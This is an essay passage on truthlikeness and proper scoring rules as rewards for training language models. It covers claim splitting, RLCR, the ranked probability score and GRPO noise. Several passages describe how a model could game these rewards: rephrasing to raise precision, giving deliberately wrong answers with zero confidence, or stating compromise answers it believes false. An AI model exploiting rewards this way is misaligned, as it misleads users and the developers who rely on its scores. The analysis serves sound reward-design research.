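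Although $y-2x$ looks contrived, familiar quantities can produce the same result. Miller later used a rectangle of 34 by 23, which we can describe by its length and breadth or by its area and perimeter. Suppose one person guesses 35 by 24 and another guesses 37 by 20. The first guess is closer on both length and breadth, but the second is closer on both area and perimeter. The rectangle has an area of 782 and a perimeter of 114, while the first guess gives 840 and 118 and the second gives 740 and 114. Someone buying turf and fencing for a garden of this size would do better with the second guess.

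### Natural features

Some philosophers reply that words like "hot" and "rainy" refer to real features of the world, whereas "minnesotan" doesn't. David Armstrong held that we learn from developed science which features are genuine. This reply is convincing for the weather. Rain fills reservoirs at any temperature, but the hot rainy days and cold dry days that count as minnesotan have little in common.

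A standard objection is that people who don't know which features are genuine can't estimate closeness to the truth at all. Suppose someone learns only that it is rainy. In ordinary terms, "cold, rainy and windy" must contain one error fewer than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the temperature and wind are. In Miller's terms, it may contain one error more, as it does if the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that evidence can also bear on which features are genuine, for instance by showing which ones have causes and effects. Someone could then calculate the distance under each candidate set of features and weight each result by the probability that the set is the genuine one.

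A bigger limitation is that several descriptions can be equally natural. Miles per gallon and gallons per 100 miles are both ordinary measures, and a garden can be described just as naturally by its sides or its area. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities. Appealing to natural features rules out "minnesotan" but doesn't settle which guess about the rectangle is closer.

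Fitelson doubts that the appeal works for probabilities either. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 1/2 and its negation 1/4. These should add up to 1 but don't. The Brier score counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences between those values and the stated probabilities, so lower is better. Changing the two numbers to 5/8 and 3/8 improves the score whether the claim is true (from 0.31 to 0.28) or false (from 0.81 to 0.78). But Fitelson constructed two other quantities that can be defined in terms of the original two, and vice versa. When the score is calculated on those quantities instead, the person's first pair of numbers does better than the second in both cases.

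Truth and falsehood aren't naturally numbers, so Fitelson sees little basis for calling 1 and 0 their natural values. He finds it more promising to argue that estimating differs from asserting. Someone who asserts a rectangle's length and breadth is committed to the area that follows, but it is less clear that someone who only estimates them is committed to everything that can be calculated from those estimates. In training, a developer can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for the probability of a particular claim and scoring only that number.

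### Do the two descriptions mean the same?

Tichý and Oddie rejected Miller's assumption that the two descriptions express the same propositions. On their view, a possibility is partly defined by its neighbors. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbors because they differ in one feature. The supposed translations of these descriptions, "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", differ in all three. If the translations expressed the same possibilities, they would have to be neighbors too, so at least one of the translations fails.

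According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kit Fine endorsed this kind of response in his work on truthmakers, the states of the world that make statements true. These states are usually partial. For example, rain makes "it is rainy" true but leaves the temperature open. "It is hot if and only if it is minnesotan" is made true by a combination of conditions, such as heat together with minnesotan weather. The two statements can therefore differ in content even if they are true in the same circumstances.

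In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, Jiří Raclavský turned Tichý's point into a dilemma in which "minnesotan" is either a defined term or a basic one. If it is short for "hot if and only if rainy", a grader should spell it out before counting errors, and "cold, rainy and windy" then has one error however anyone phrases it. If it is basic, "not minnesotan" implies nothing about rain, so the two answers make different claims. Miller's argument works only if the term is basic when he counts errors and defined when he translates.

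In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Miller and Taliga (2008) answered with an example from mathematics. A mathematician can build the theory of ordering from "less than" or from "less than or equal to", and the choice makes no important difference. They saw no more reason to give "rainy" priority over "minnesotan".

Both sides agree that the error count changes with the choice of basic terms, but they disagree about whether an acceptable measure of truthlikeness may depend on that choice. Raclavský accepts that it does, and defines truthlikeness as a relation between a claim, the truth and a system of concepts. This removes the contradiction, because one claim can be closer to the truth than another in one system and further from it in a different system. But the definition gives a grader no basis for choosing a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the result as worrying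 for science. Two groups of researchers could observe the same weather and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group's conclusions would be close to the truth and the other's far from it.

Raclavský's earlier paper *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* compares Miller's demand to expecting a distance to be the same number in meters and in yards. The sensible procedure is to convert both measurements to one unit before comparing them. This is good advice for a grader, but the analogy understates the problem. In the car and rectangle examples, the grader's choice of description can change which answer is closer to the truth, whereas converting meters to yards can't change which of two objects is nearer.

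### Measurement error

Eyre, by contrast, thinks the ranking can stay the same when the question is redescribed, if the measure accounts for uncertainty. Suppose that measurements of $x$ and $y$ have independent errors of the same typical size, $a$. Eyre scores each theory by how improbable its distance from the observation is, which here means adding the squared differences and dividing by $a^2$. Theory B scores $0.01/a^2$ and theory A $0.073/a^2$, so B fits better.

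In terms of $p$ and $q$, the measurement errors are no longer independent, because an error in $x$ affects both. Once the calculation accounts for this dependence, it gives exactly the same two scores. A later paper, *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024), extends the approach to the weather example.

The result depends on knowing where the errors come from. If $p$ and $q$ instead had independent errors of equal size, theory A would score $0.006/a^2$ and theory B $0.13/a^2$, and A would fit better. In science, facts about the instruments can decide between these assumptions. Eyre accepts that the ranking breaks down when both the prediction and the observation are exact, but he regards that case as irrelevant to science. It is the normal case when a grader checks a chatbot's answer against a known date, because graders usually treat the reference answer as exact.

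### What the question asks for

The simplest reply is that things are always close in some respect, and the purpose of the question determines which respect matters. In Eyre's example, an inn many miles down the road may in practice be closer for a hungry traveler than one just across a raging river.

Which answer about the car's fuel use is closer also depends on what the driver wants to know. With a 10-gallon tank, the car can go 200 miles. The answers "12" and "30" imply 120 and 300 miles, so "12" is closer for a driver asking how far the car can go. Over 10,000 miles, the car will use 500 gallons. The two answers imply 833 and 333 gallons, so "30" is closer for a driver asking how much fuel to budget for.

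The choice of scale doesn't settle how much each error matters. If a car can go 200 miles on a tank, a driver who plans a 300-mile trip without refueling will run out of fuel 100 miles short, while one who expects only 120 miles will stop for fuel too soon. A measure of distance from the truth treats overestimates and underestimates alike unless its designer adds a heavier penalty for one of them.

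This reply gives up a lot for Popper's purposes, because he wanted to say that science gets closer to the truth, and not just closer with respect to whatever interests people at the time. A training signal only has to compare answers to a question that somebody has asked.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Miller's argument was about scientific theories, so applying it to rewards for language models is an inference. The argument matters for any reward that counts true claims, because the count depends on how a program divides the answer into claims.

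Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955, aged 76. Suppose one model gives his dates as 1884–1960 and another gives 1879–1959. Ignoring months, each model could instead give the same information as a year of death and an age at death.

| Dates | Stated as birth and death | Correct | Total error | Stated as death and age | Correct | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1884–1960 | Born 1884, died 1960 | 0 of 2 | 10 years | Died 1960, aged 76 | 1 of 2 | 5 years |
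| 1879–1959 | Born 1879, died 1959 | 1 of 2 | 4 years | Died 1959, aged 80 | 0 of 2 | 8 years |

The ranking reverses if the grader adds up the errors in years instead of counting correct claims, and people use both descriptions every day.

A model in training could exploit this, because programs that split answers into claims generally follow the wording. Suppose a model is 90% sure of someone's age at death but only 50% sure of the birth year and 50% sure of the death year. If it gives both years, its expected precision is 50%. If it gives the death year and the age, its expected precision is 70%. The model can therefore raise its score by rephrasing, without telling the reader anything more.

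The score also depends on how finely a text is split into claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists equal weighting of claims as one of the method's basic assumptions. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist and chemist, was born in Warsaw in 1868", in which only the year is wrong. The precision is 50% if a program extracts one claim about who she was and one about her birth, but 80% if it extracts her origin, two professions, birthplace and birth year as separate claims.

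It is less clear how much this affects real scores. Jiang and colleagues' filter for trivial and repeated claims only slightly lowered the scores of Mistral's ordinary biographies. The filter made a large difference only after the model had learned to exploit the score, which training on the score might teach it to do.

Newer studies mostly test whether splitting helps a checker reach the right verdict, which is indirect evidence about scores. *CREDENCE* (2026) tested a checker on five sets of claims, with and without splitting. Splitting raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims already make a single assertion, and by 25.8 points on the complex scientific claims in SciFact. The paper also warns that FActScore-style splitting often divides claims too finely and weakens wording about certainty and sources. Splitting can drop a phrase such as "according to his sister",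 so that the checker no longer judges what the answer said.

By contrast, *DecMetrics* (2025) found that splitting claims slightly worsened fact-checking. Its checkers accepted a claim only if the source supported every part, so they could reject an otherwise sound claim over a minor detail that was hard to verify. The rule for combining the parts can matter as much as the split. If a checker supports two parts of a claim and refutes the third, a majority vote accepts the claim, but a rule that requires support for every part rejects it. *CREDENCE* describes both kinds of rule.

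One way to stop a model from choosing its own units is to apply the same list of points to every answer. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared a frame of six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) with a scheme that extracts as many facts as a claim contains. The six-slot frame, unlike the flexible scheme, broke short claims into pieces too incomplete to check. A fixed list should therefore suit the particular question, like the checklists Wang and colleagues prepared for their questions.

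### Choosing the description in advance

Some measures of closeness to the truth give the same result however a question is described, but no such measure can give credit for near misses.

In the weather example, seven of the eight states are false, and there are 5,040 ways to arrange them. For each arrangement, someone could define three new yes-or-no features that put the false states in those positions and leave the true state with no errors. A measure that gives the same result under all these descriptions must treat the seven false states alike. It can depend only on whether an answer allows the true state and how many false ones it allows. So "cold, rainy and windy" must tie with "cold, dry and still", just as 1880 ties with 1780 under Levi's formula.

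Even rewards for informativeness can depend on the description if they measure the width of a range. Suppose cars get between 10 and 50 miles per gallon. The answer "between 10 and 20" covers a quarter of that range, so it carries 2 bits. In gallons per 100 miles, the full range is 2 to 10 and the same answer is 5 to 10, which covers five eighths of the range and carries only about 0.7 bits.

A reward for closeness therefore needs a particular description, and the user's question is the best place to get it. If someone asks for a birth year, the grader can measure the error in years. If an answer gives the year of death and the age at death instead, the grader can work out the birth year and score that. The grader must choose the units before it sees the answers and convert every answer to them. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so scoring each one in units taken from its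 own wording would make the comparison meaningless.

Many requests don't specify a quantity. For "Tell me about Einstein", a developer who writes a checklist has to decide whether to give more weight to his dates or his lifespan. Where reasonable descriptions of a question lead to different rankings, the developer could also leave the answers unranked. Some training methods learn from pairs of answers in which one is better, so the developer could easily omit the disputed pairs. For a general question about the car's fuel use, training would then teach the model to prefer "15" to "12", but it would not use the comparison between "12" and "30".

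## Would rewarding closeness make a model say what it believes?

A grader can score any answer about a birth year by how many years it is from the correct one. A model that is uncertain of the correct year does best by giving the answer it expects to be closest, which may not be an answer it believes.

Niiniluoto explored this kind of expectation in 1977, as a way to estimate how close a theory is to the truth when nobody knows what the truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it expected truthlikeness and defines it as

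$$\mathbf{E}TL(A\mid e)=\sum_i TL(A\mid C_i)\,P(C_i\mid e)$$

Here the $C_i$ are the complete answers that might be true, $TL(A\mid C_i)$ is the truthlikeness that answer $A$ would have if $C_i$ were true, and $P(C_i\mid e)$ is the credence in $C_i$ given the evidence $e$. Niiniluoto was writing about science, so the link to training is an inference. If truthlikeness is the reward, this sum is the model's expected reward, and training favors whichever answer makes it largest.

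### The best single answer

Suppose a model thinks that someone was born in 1810 (40%), 1820 (25%) or 1850 (35%), and has to name one year.

| Reward | Best answer | Model's credence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 1810, the most probable year | 40% |
| Minus the error in years | 1820, the median | 25% |
| Minus the squared error | 1826 or 1827, next to the mean | 0% |

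The median is the best answer in the second row because moving the answer a year later adds a year of error if the truth is earlier and removes one if the truth is later. The expected error is therefore smallest where half the credence lies on each side. Squaring makes large errors count for much more, so the best answer moves towards the distant possibility of 1850, from the median to the mean.

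The mean can be an answer the model is certain is false. If the model gives equal credence to 1810 and 1850 and none to any other year, the expected squared error is 800 for "1810" and 400 for "1830", so it does best by saying "1830". Even if it were 90% sure of 1810 and gave the other 10% to 1850, it would do best by saying "1814".

Penalizing the plain error instead of its square removes the model's incentive to say "1830" but gives it no reason to avoid that answer. If the model thinks 1810 and 1850 are each 50% likely, every year from 1810 to 1850 has the same expected error, 20 years.

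A penalty that rises more and more slowly as the error grows does better. If the penalty is the square root of the error, the average penalty is 3.2 for "1810" and 4.5 for "1830". With this kind of penalty, one of the years the model considers possible is always a best answer, though it may not be the most probable one. A model with 40% credence in 1810 and 30% each in 1850 and 1851 would do best by saying "1850".

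An answer that compromises between the possibilities, like "1830", isn't always misleading. Someone who asks for an estimate of a crowd's size expects a compromise. But someone who asks when a person was born will take "1830" as a claim about that year.

### "About 1830" or "1810 or 1850"?

The model could instead say "about 1830", or it could name both years. The table gives the expected scores of five answers when the model is split evenly between 1810 and 1850. It assumes the grader takes "about 1830" to mean 1825 to 1835. The first two columns average over all the years an answer allows, as Tichý and Oddie did. The third is Niiniluoto's min-sum measure, with equal weights and the years 1800 to 1899 as the possibilities. Lower is better in these three columns. The last column applies Ellinger and Groh's utility for informative truths, where higher is better.

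| Answer | Error | Squared error | Min-sum | Informative truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 20 | 800 | 0.105 | −0.23 |
| 1830 | 20 | 400 | 0.104 | −1 |
| About 1830 | 20 | 410 | 0.111 | −1 |
| Between 1810 and 1850 | 20 | 540 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| 1810 or 1850 | 20 | 800 | 0.007 | 0.49 |

The average error is the same for all five answers, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the honest one. "1830" does best on squared error, with "about 1830" a close second. The model is certain that the person wasn't born between 1825 and 1835, so it doesn't believe "about 1830" either, even though "about" sounds more modest. "1810 or 1850" does clearly best in the last two columns, which both measure something besides average distance. Min-sum gives separate credit for including the truth, and the utility penalizes every false answer.

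A list of years still leaves out how likely each one is. Under the utility in the last column, the model should say "1810 or 1850" whether its credence in 1810 is 50% or 90%. Once that credence passes about 96%, the model should say only "1810". To find out what the model believes, a developer has to ask for probabilities and score those.

### Paying for honest probabilities

In *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a way to score forecasts that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the modern definition. If $S(P,Q)$ is the average penalty that someone with credences $Q$ expects for stating probabilities $P$, the score is proper when

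$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$. It is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the minimum.

Brier's own score for a yes-or-no claim is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone whose credence is $c$ expects a penalty of

$$c(1-p)^2+(1-c)p^2=(p-c)^2+c(1-c)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the squared term is zero only when $p=c$, so the forecaster does best by reporting their actual credence. With a credence of 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying "70%" and 0.30 for saying "100%". If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, it would be 0.42 for saying "70%" and 0.30 for saying "100%", so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

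The Brier score penalizes large distortions much more than small ones. A model that is 70% sure and says "80%" scores only 0.01 worse on average than if it had said "70%", a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

For a question with many possible answers, the usual Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. This version doesn't depend on how far a wrong answer is from the right one. If there are eight planets, someone certain that there are nine gets a penalty of 1 for giving no probability to "8" and another 1 for giving full probability to "9", a total of 2. Someone certain that there are 20 also gets a penalty of 2.

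Another common proper score, the logarithmic score, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true answer, so nothing else in the forecast affects it. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, gives an example with three true claims, such as that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Someone starts with credences of 20%, 81% and 81% in these claims. Learning that it is hot raises their first credence to 100% but, because of how their credences depend on one another, lowers the other two to 3% each. The logarithmic score improves because their probability for the complete truth has risen from 0.3% to 1.6%, even though they are now badly wrong about two of the three claims.

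The philosopher James Joyce suggested that scoring a person's other beliefs would account for closeness. For example, Kepler was wrong about the exact shape of the Earth's orbit, but his error led to more true beliefs than Copernicus's did. This doesn't work if every statement counts equally. Schoenfield (2022) explains in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* that someone who believes there are seven planets is then right about no more statements than someone who believes there is one, just as the false weather reports all had equally many true consequences. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace therefore proposed giving some statements more weight.

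### Oddie's objection

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019), Oddie argued that no choice of weights will make a proper score respect closeness to the truth. His argument depends on a condition called Proximity. When a person gives some probability to several complete answers, being certain of one that is closest to the truth must be at least as accurate as the person's actual credences.

Oddie also assumed that the penalty for a claim falls as credence in a truth rises, treats a claim and its negation symmetrically, and has an upper limit, and that the total penalty is a weighted sum of the penalties for individual claims. These assumptions allow a short proof of the conflict.

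Suppose that reporting certainty in a claim brings a penalty of 0 if the claim is true and the largest penalty, 1, if it is false. Someone with a credence of one half would expect a penalty of one half for reporting certainty. If the score is strictly proper, the expected penalty for honestly reporting 50% must be lower than that.

Suppose there are eight planets. One person is certain there are seven, another is certain there are nine, and a third gives each number a probability of one half. On any claim where the first two agree, all three get the same penalty. Where they disagree, one gets a penalty of 1 and the other gets 0, while the third gets less than one half. The third person's total penalty is therefore lower than the average of the other two, so at least one of them does worse than the third. But seven and nine are equally close to eight, so Proximity requires both of them to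 do at least as well as the third. The weights make no difference, because the third person's penalty is no higher than the average of the other two on any claim.

Schoenfield and Dunn replied that Proximity is too strong. Schoenfield argued that under Proximity, only the credence in the truth and the closeness of the remaining credence to the truth can matter. A score can reward closeness and also reward spreading credence evenly over false answers. Dunn argued that someone certain of one false answer has overcommitted, much as a person who believes a specific falsehood has made a worse mistake than one who suspends judgment.

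Schoenfield added a practical argument. Suppose someone will have to bet on a false claim, and all odds are equally likely. If their credence in the claim is $x$, their expected loss is proportional to $x^2/2$. Someone certain of "9" therefore has an expected loss of 1/2, while someone with a credence of one half in each of "7" and "9" has an expected loss of 1/8 on each, or 1/4 in total.

These replies are convincing when applied to a chatbot. A reader told "seven or nine, equally likely" knows to check, but wouldn't know to if told a confident "nine". The proof also shows that a reward satisfying Proximity could not be strictly proper, so it would not reliably elicit honest probabilities.

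### Scoring every "at most"

For numbers, a proper score that takes account of distance already exists. The ranked probability score applies the Brier score to each claim of the form "there are at most $m$":

$$\mathrm{RPS}=\sum_m\left(F(m)-[\text{truth}\le m]\right)^2$$

where $F(m)$ is the stated probability that the number is at most $m$, and the bracket is 1 if the truth is at most $m$ and 0 otherwise. With eight planets, someone certain of nine is wrong only about "at most 8" and pays 1. Someone certain of 20 is wrong about every claim from "at most 8" to "at most 19" and pays 12. Each term is a Brier score, so honest probabilities still do best. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the version for continuous quantities is the most popular score for such quantities in meteorology.

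The score violates Proximity, as the proof implies it must. An even split between seven and nine is penalized 0.5, half as much as certainty in either number. The score supports the replies to Oddie because it is proper and gives credit for near misses.

Schoenfield describes a person whose evidence supports a 90% credence in eight planets and 10% in one. If there are eight, a 10% credence in seven would be penalized less than a 10% credence in one, so the person might be tempted to move the 10% from one to seven. The table gives the expected penalty for doing so, first under a version of the ranked probability score that doesn't square the differences and then under the ranked probability score itself.

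| Stated probabilities | Plain differences | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% eight, 10% one (honest) | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 90% eight, 10% seven | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 100% eight | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both scores give credit for closeness, but only the second makes honesty the best policy.

The ranked probability score also has an equivalent form that explains how it avoids the "1830" problem:

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

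Here $y$ is the truth, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the stated probabilities. The first term is the average error, which was 20 years for all five answers about the birth year. The second reduces the penalty for answers that express uncertainty. "1810" and "1830" express none, so their penalty is still 20. The penalty falls to 18.2 for spreading the probability evenly over 1825 to 1835, to 13.2 for spreading it evenly over 1810 to 1850, and to 10 for giving 1810 and 1850 a probability of one half each, which is what the model believes.

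Moving probability closer to the truth doesn't always improve the score. Suppose there are eight planets and a forecast gives 90% to six and 10% to seven. Its penalty is 1.81. Moving the 10% from seven to ten, which is further from the truth, would reduce the penalty to 1.64, because the forecast would then give some probability to the true claim that there are eight or more planets. Schoenfield showed that the closer forecast always scores better if two forecasts differ only by swapping credences between numbers on the same side of the truth.

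The choice of claims to score matters too. Scoring every claim of the form "between $a$ and $b$" treats the numbers on a scale unequally, because those in the middle fall within more ranges than those at the ends. On a scale of four numbers, each middle number belongs to six ranges and each end number to four. Schoenfield gives a case in which moving credence towards the truth leaves such a score unchanged.

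As with the car's fuel use, the right claims also depend on what the answer is for. In Schoenfield's example, a host who needs chairs for 15 guests should count 14 as closer to the truth than 13. But if the guests have to pair up for a game, 13 is closer because it is odd, like 15.

When an answer is made up of separate features, a developer can ask the model for a probability for each feature and add up the Brier scores. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, a model that is certain of "cold, rainy and windy" gets a penalty of 1, and a model that is certain of "cold, dry and still" gets a penalty of 3. The developer could do the same for the points on a checklist. The model would still do best by reporting its honest probabilities, but Miller's objection would still apply, because a different set of basic features could reverse the order of the two wrong answers.

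### Answers with no natural order

Occupations, causes of death and authors of novels don't lie on a scale. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a more general family, called kernel scores, which replace $|X-y|$ with some other distance $h(X,y)$. The result is proper if, for any numbers $\alpha_i$ that add up to zero,

$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,h(x_i,x_j)\le 0$$

Roughly, this means the answers could be drawn as points in a space, perhaps with many dimensions, where $h$ is the squared distance between any two of them.

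Plausible distances can fail this test. Suppose a model knows that someone was a composer, a painter or a novelist, and gives each a probability of one third. The developer has also listed "critic" and "teacher". Each of these two is at a distance of 1 from the other three occupations, and all other pairs of different occupations are at a distance of 2. If the model reports its real credences, its expected penalty is 0.67. If it instead gives critic and teacher a probability of one half each, its expected penalty is 0.50. It does better by naming two occupations that it knows are wrong, which is the "1830" problem again.

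Reducing the longer distances from 2 to 1.7 solves the problem in this example without changing the order of the distances. The penalty is then 0.567 for the honest report and 0.575 for the false one. McCutcheon (2020), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, proved that every set of possibilities has a proper score that values closeness, in a sense based on Schoenfield's. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also defends a unified account against Oddie.

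McCutcheon's result shows that a suitable score exists, but it doesn't determine how far a painter is from a teacher. A developer has to choose the distances and may then have to adjust them to keep the score proper. As the distances become more equal, a near miss gets less credit. The conflict between closeness and honest probabilities therefore has a practical solution for ordered quantities, but for most other questions a developer would still need a defensible measure of distance.

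### Training with a proper score

The best-known training method of this kind doesn't measure distance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

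They proved that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's actual chance of being right. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The Brier part of the reward makes $q=p$ the best confidence to state, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the most probable answer.

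The first term is essential because a model rewarded only on the Brier score of its stated uncertainty can get full marks by giving an answer it knows is wrong and saying that the answer is certainly wrong. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison method that uses this kind of reward.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would bring this problem back, because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct would earn $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is between zero and about 65%. In that range, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

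Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They also trained the model separately on mathematics. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

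| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
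| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate, and the model still got almost as many answers right. On tasks the model hadn't trained on, RLCR improved calibration, while ordinary right-or-wrong training made it worse.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model rewarded only for whether its answers were right reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the instruction.

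Like the speaker who always answers "50% yes", a model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 62.1% of the time, always saying "62.1%" would give it no calibration error and an average Brier penalty of 0.235. RLCR's penalty of 0.21 is only a little better. RLCR did learn to tell some right answers from wrong ones. It gives a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

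On unfamiliar tasks, the stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

In the earlier birth date example, if the grader accepts only exact dates, RLCR would train the model to say "14 March 1902, 30% confident". That is much more honest than stating the day without a caveat, but the model couldn't add that it is 90% sure of the year. If the grader also accepted coarse answers, the model would choose the century, because the average reward would be 0.98 for the century, 0.81 for the year and 0.09 for the day. RLCR also gives no credit for near misses. If the correct answer is 1879, "1880" and "1780" both score −0.36 when given with 60% confidence.

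A developer could address both problems by asking the model to assign a probability to each of several years and scoring the answer with the ranked probability score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) goes part of the way by training language models to reason about a distribution of answers, not just the most likely one.

A developer could also score the model's samples directly. Waghmare and Ziegel give a formula that estimates a kernel score from a set of sampled answers, using their average distance from the truth minus half their average distance from one another. GRPO already samples several answers to each question, so a developer could use this formula to reward the whole group. A model split between 1810 and 1850 would then do best by giving each year about half the time. Together, its answers would reflect its uncertainty, but a reader who saw only one would not know about the other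 year.

### Confidence in what?

RLCR compares a model's stated confidence with the grader's verdict, so it teaches the model to state how often the grader will approve, which isn't quite the same as stating its own credence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tried to reward the match between stated and internal confidence, which they call faithful calibration.

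Like Ellinger and Groh, they judge the model's internal confidence by how consistent its sampled responses are. The model also states a confidence for each sentence it writes. A sentence counts as faithful if the two confidence levels differ by less than a set threshold. The reward combines faithfulness with terms for correct answers, confidence that matches accuracy, and the right format.

The "metacognitive feedback" in the title is an extra step. The model predicts what share of its sentences are faithful, and the researchers compute

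$$Z=1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If a response is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by $1+Z$. Suppose three quarters of its sentences are faithful. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted exactly that share, and 1.75 if it predicted one quarter. Accurate self-assessment therefore increases the reward for a faithful response but can't make up for a lack of faithfulness.

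After this training, another language model turns the numbers into ordinary hedges suited to the context. Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks and found that it made stated confidence more faithful than earlier methods did, without reducing accuracy. Metacognitive feedback improved the results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Human evaluators rated the hedged text above the strongest competing method's in an average of 96% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

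This is closer to a test of honesty than RLCR is, but consistency is only a proxy for belief. A model could also become more faithful by making its answers more uniform and always claiming to be certain. The terms for accuracy and factual calibration discourage this because they penalize confident errors.

Those terms can also conflict with faithfulness. When Gemma consistently gave the wrong year for Harold Urey's birth, a reward for faithfulness would have favored nearly complete confidence. A reward for factual calibration would train it to sound less sure if it is often wrong when its answers agree. If a developer uses both rewards, their relative weights determine whether the model reports how confident it is or how often it is right.

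## Can graders measure degrees of truth reliably enough to train on?

Rewarding near misses requires a grader that can tell them from wild guesses. A score from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits of information per answer, while a pass/fail label carries at most 1. But if the grader would give the same answer a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow, some of the extra information is noise.

### Small differences, full-strength updates

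The training algorithm can magnify this noise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

| Rewards of four answers | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
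| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.21 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

If the answers in the second row are equally good and the grader's scores vary at random by 0.01, training responds to that noise as strongly as it does to the large differences in the first row. A pass/fail grader that passes all four answers causes no update, which is the correct response. But if it wrongly fails one of them, as in the last row, that answer gets the largest penalty in the table.

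Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make the same argument about noise. They treat each reward as the answer's real quality plus a random error, and conclude that dividing by the standard deviation does harm when the errors are large compared with the real differences in quality. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on chat requests with a graded reward, leaving out the division raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Their graded reward measured general quality, so the result may not hold for factual scores.

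Rewards of 0 and 1 limit the magnification, because in a group of eight answers that don't all get the same reward, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with fractional rewards in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They trained models to recommend films, using suggestions posted on Reddit. If the reward is the share of people who suggested a film, one vote out of 40 can affect training as much as a unanimous vote. One run with such a reward broke down after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on length, did as well as a 0/1 reward. The researchers therefore regard the magnification as a worst case, not the typical result.

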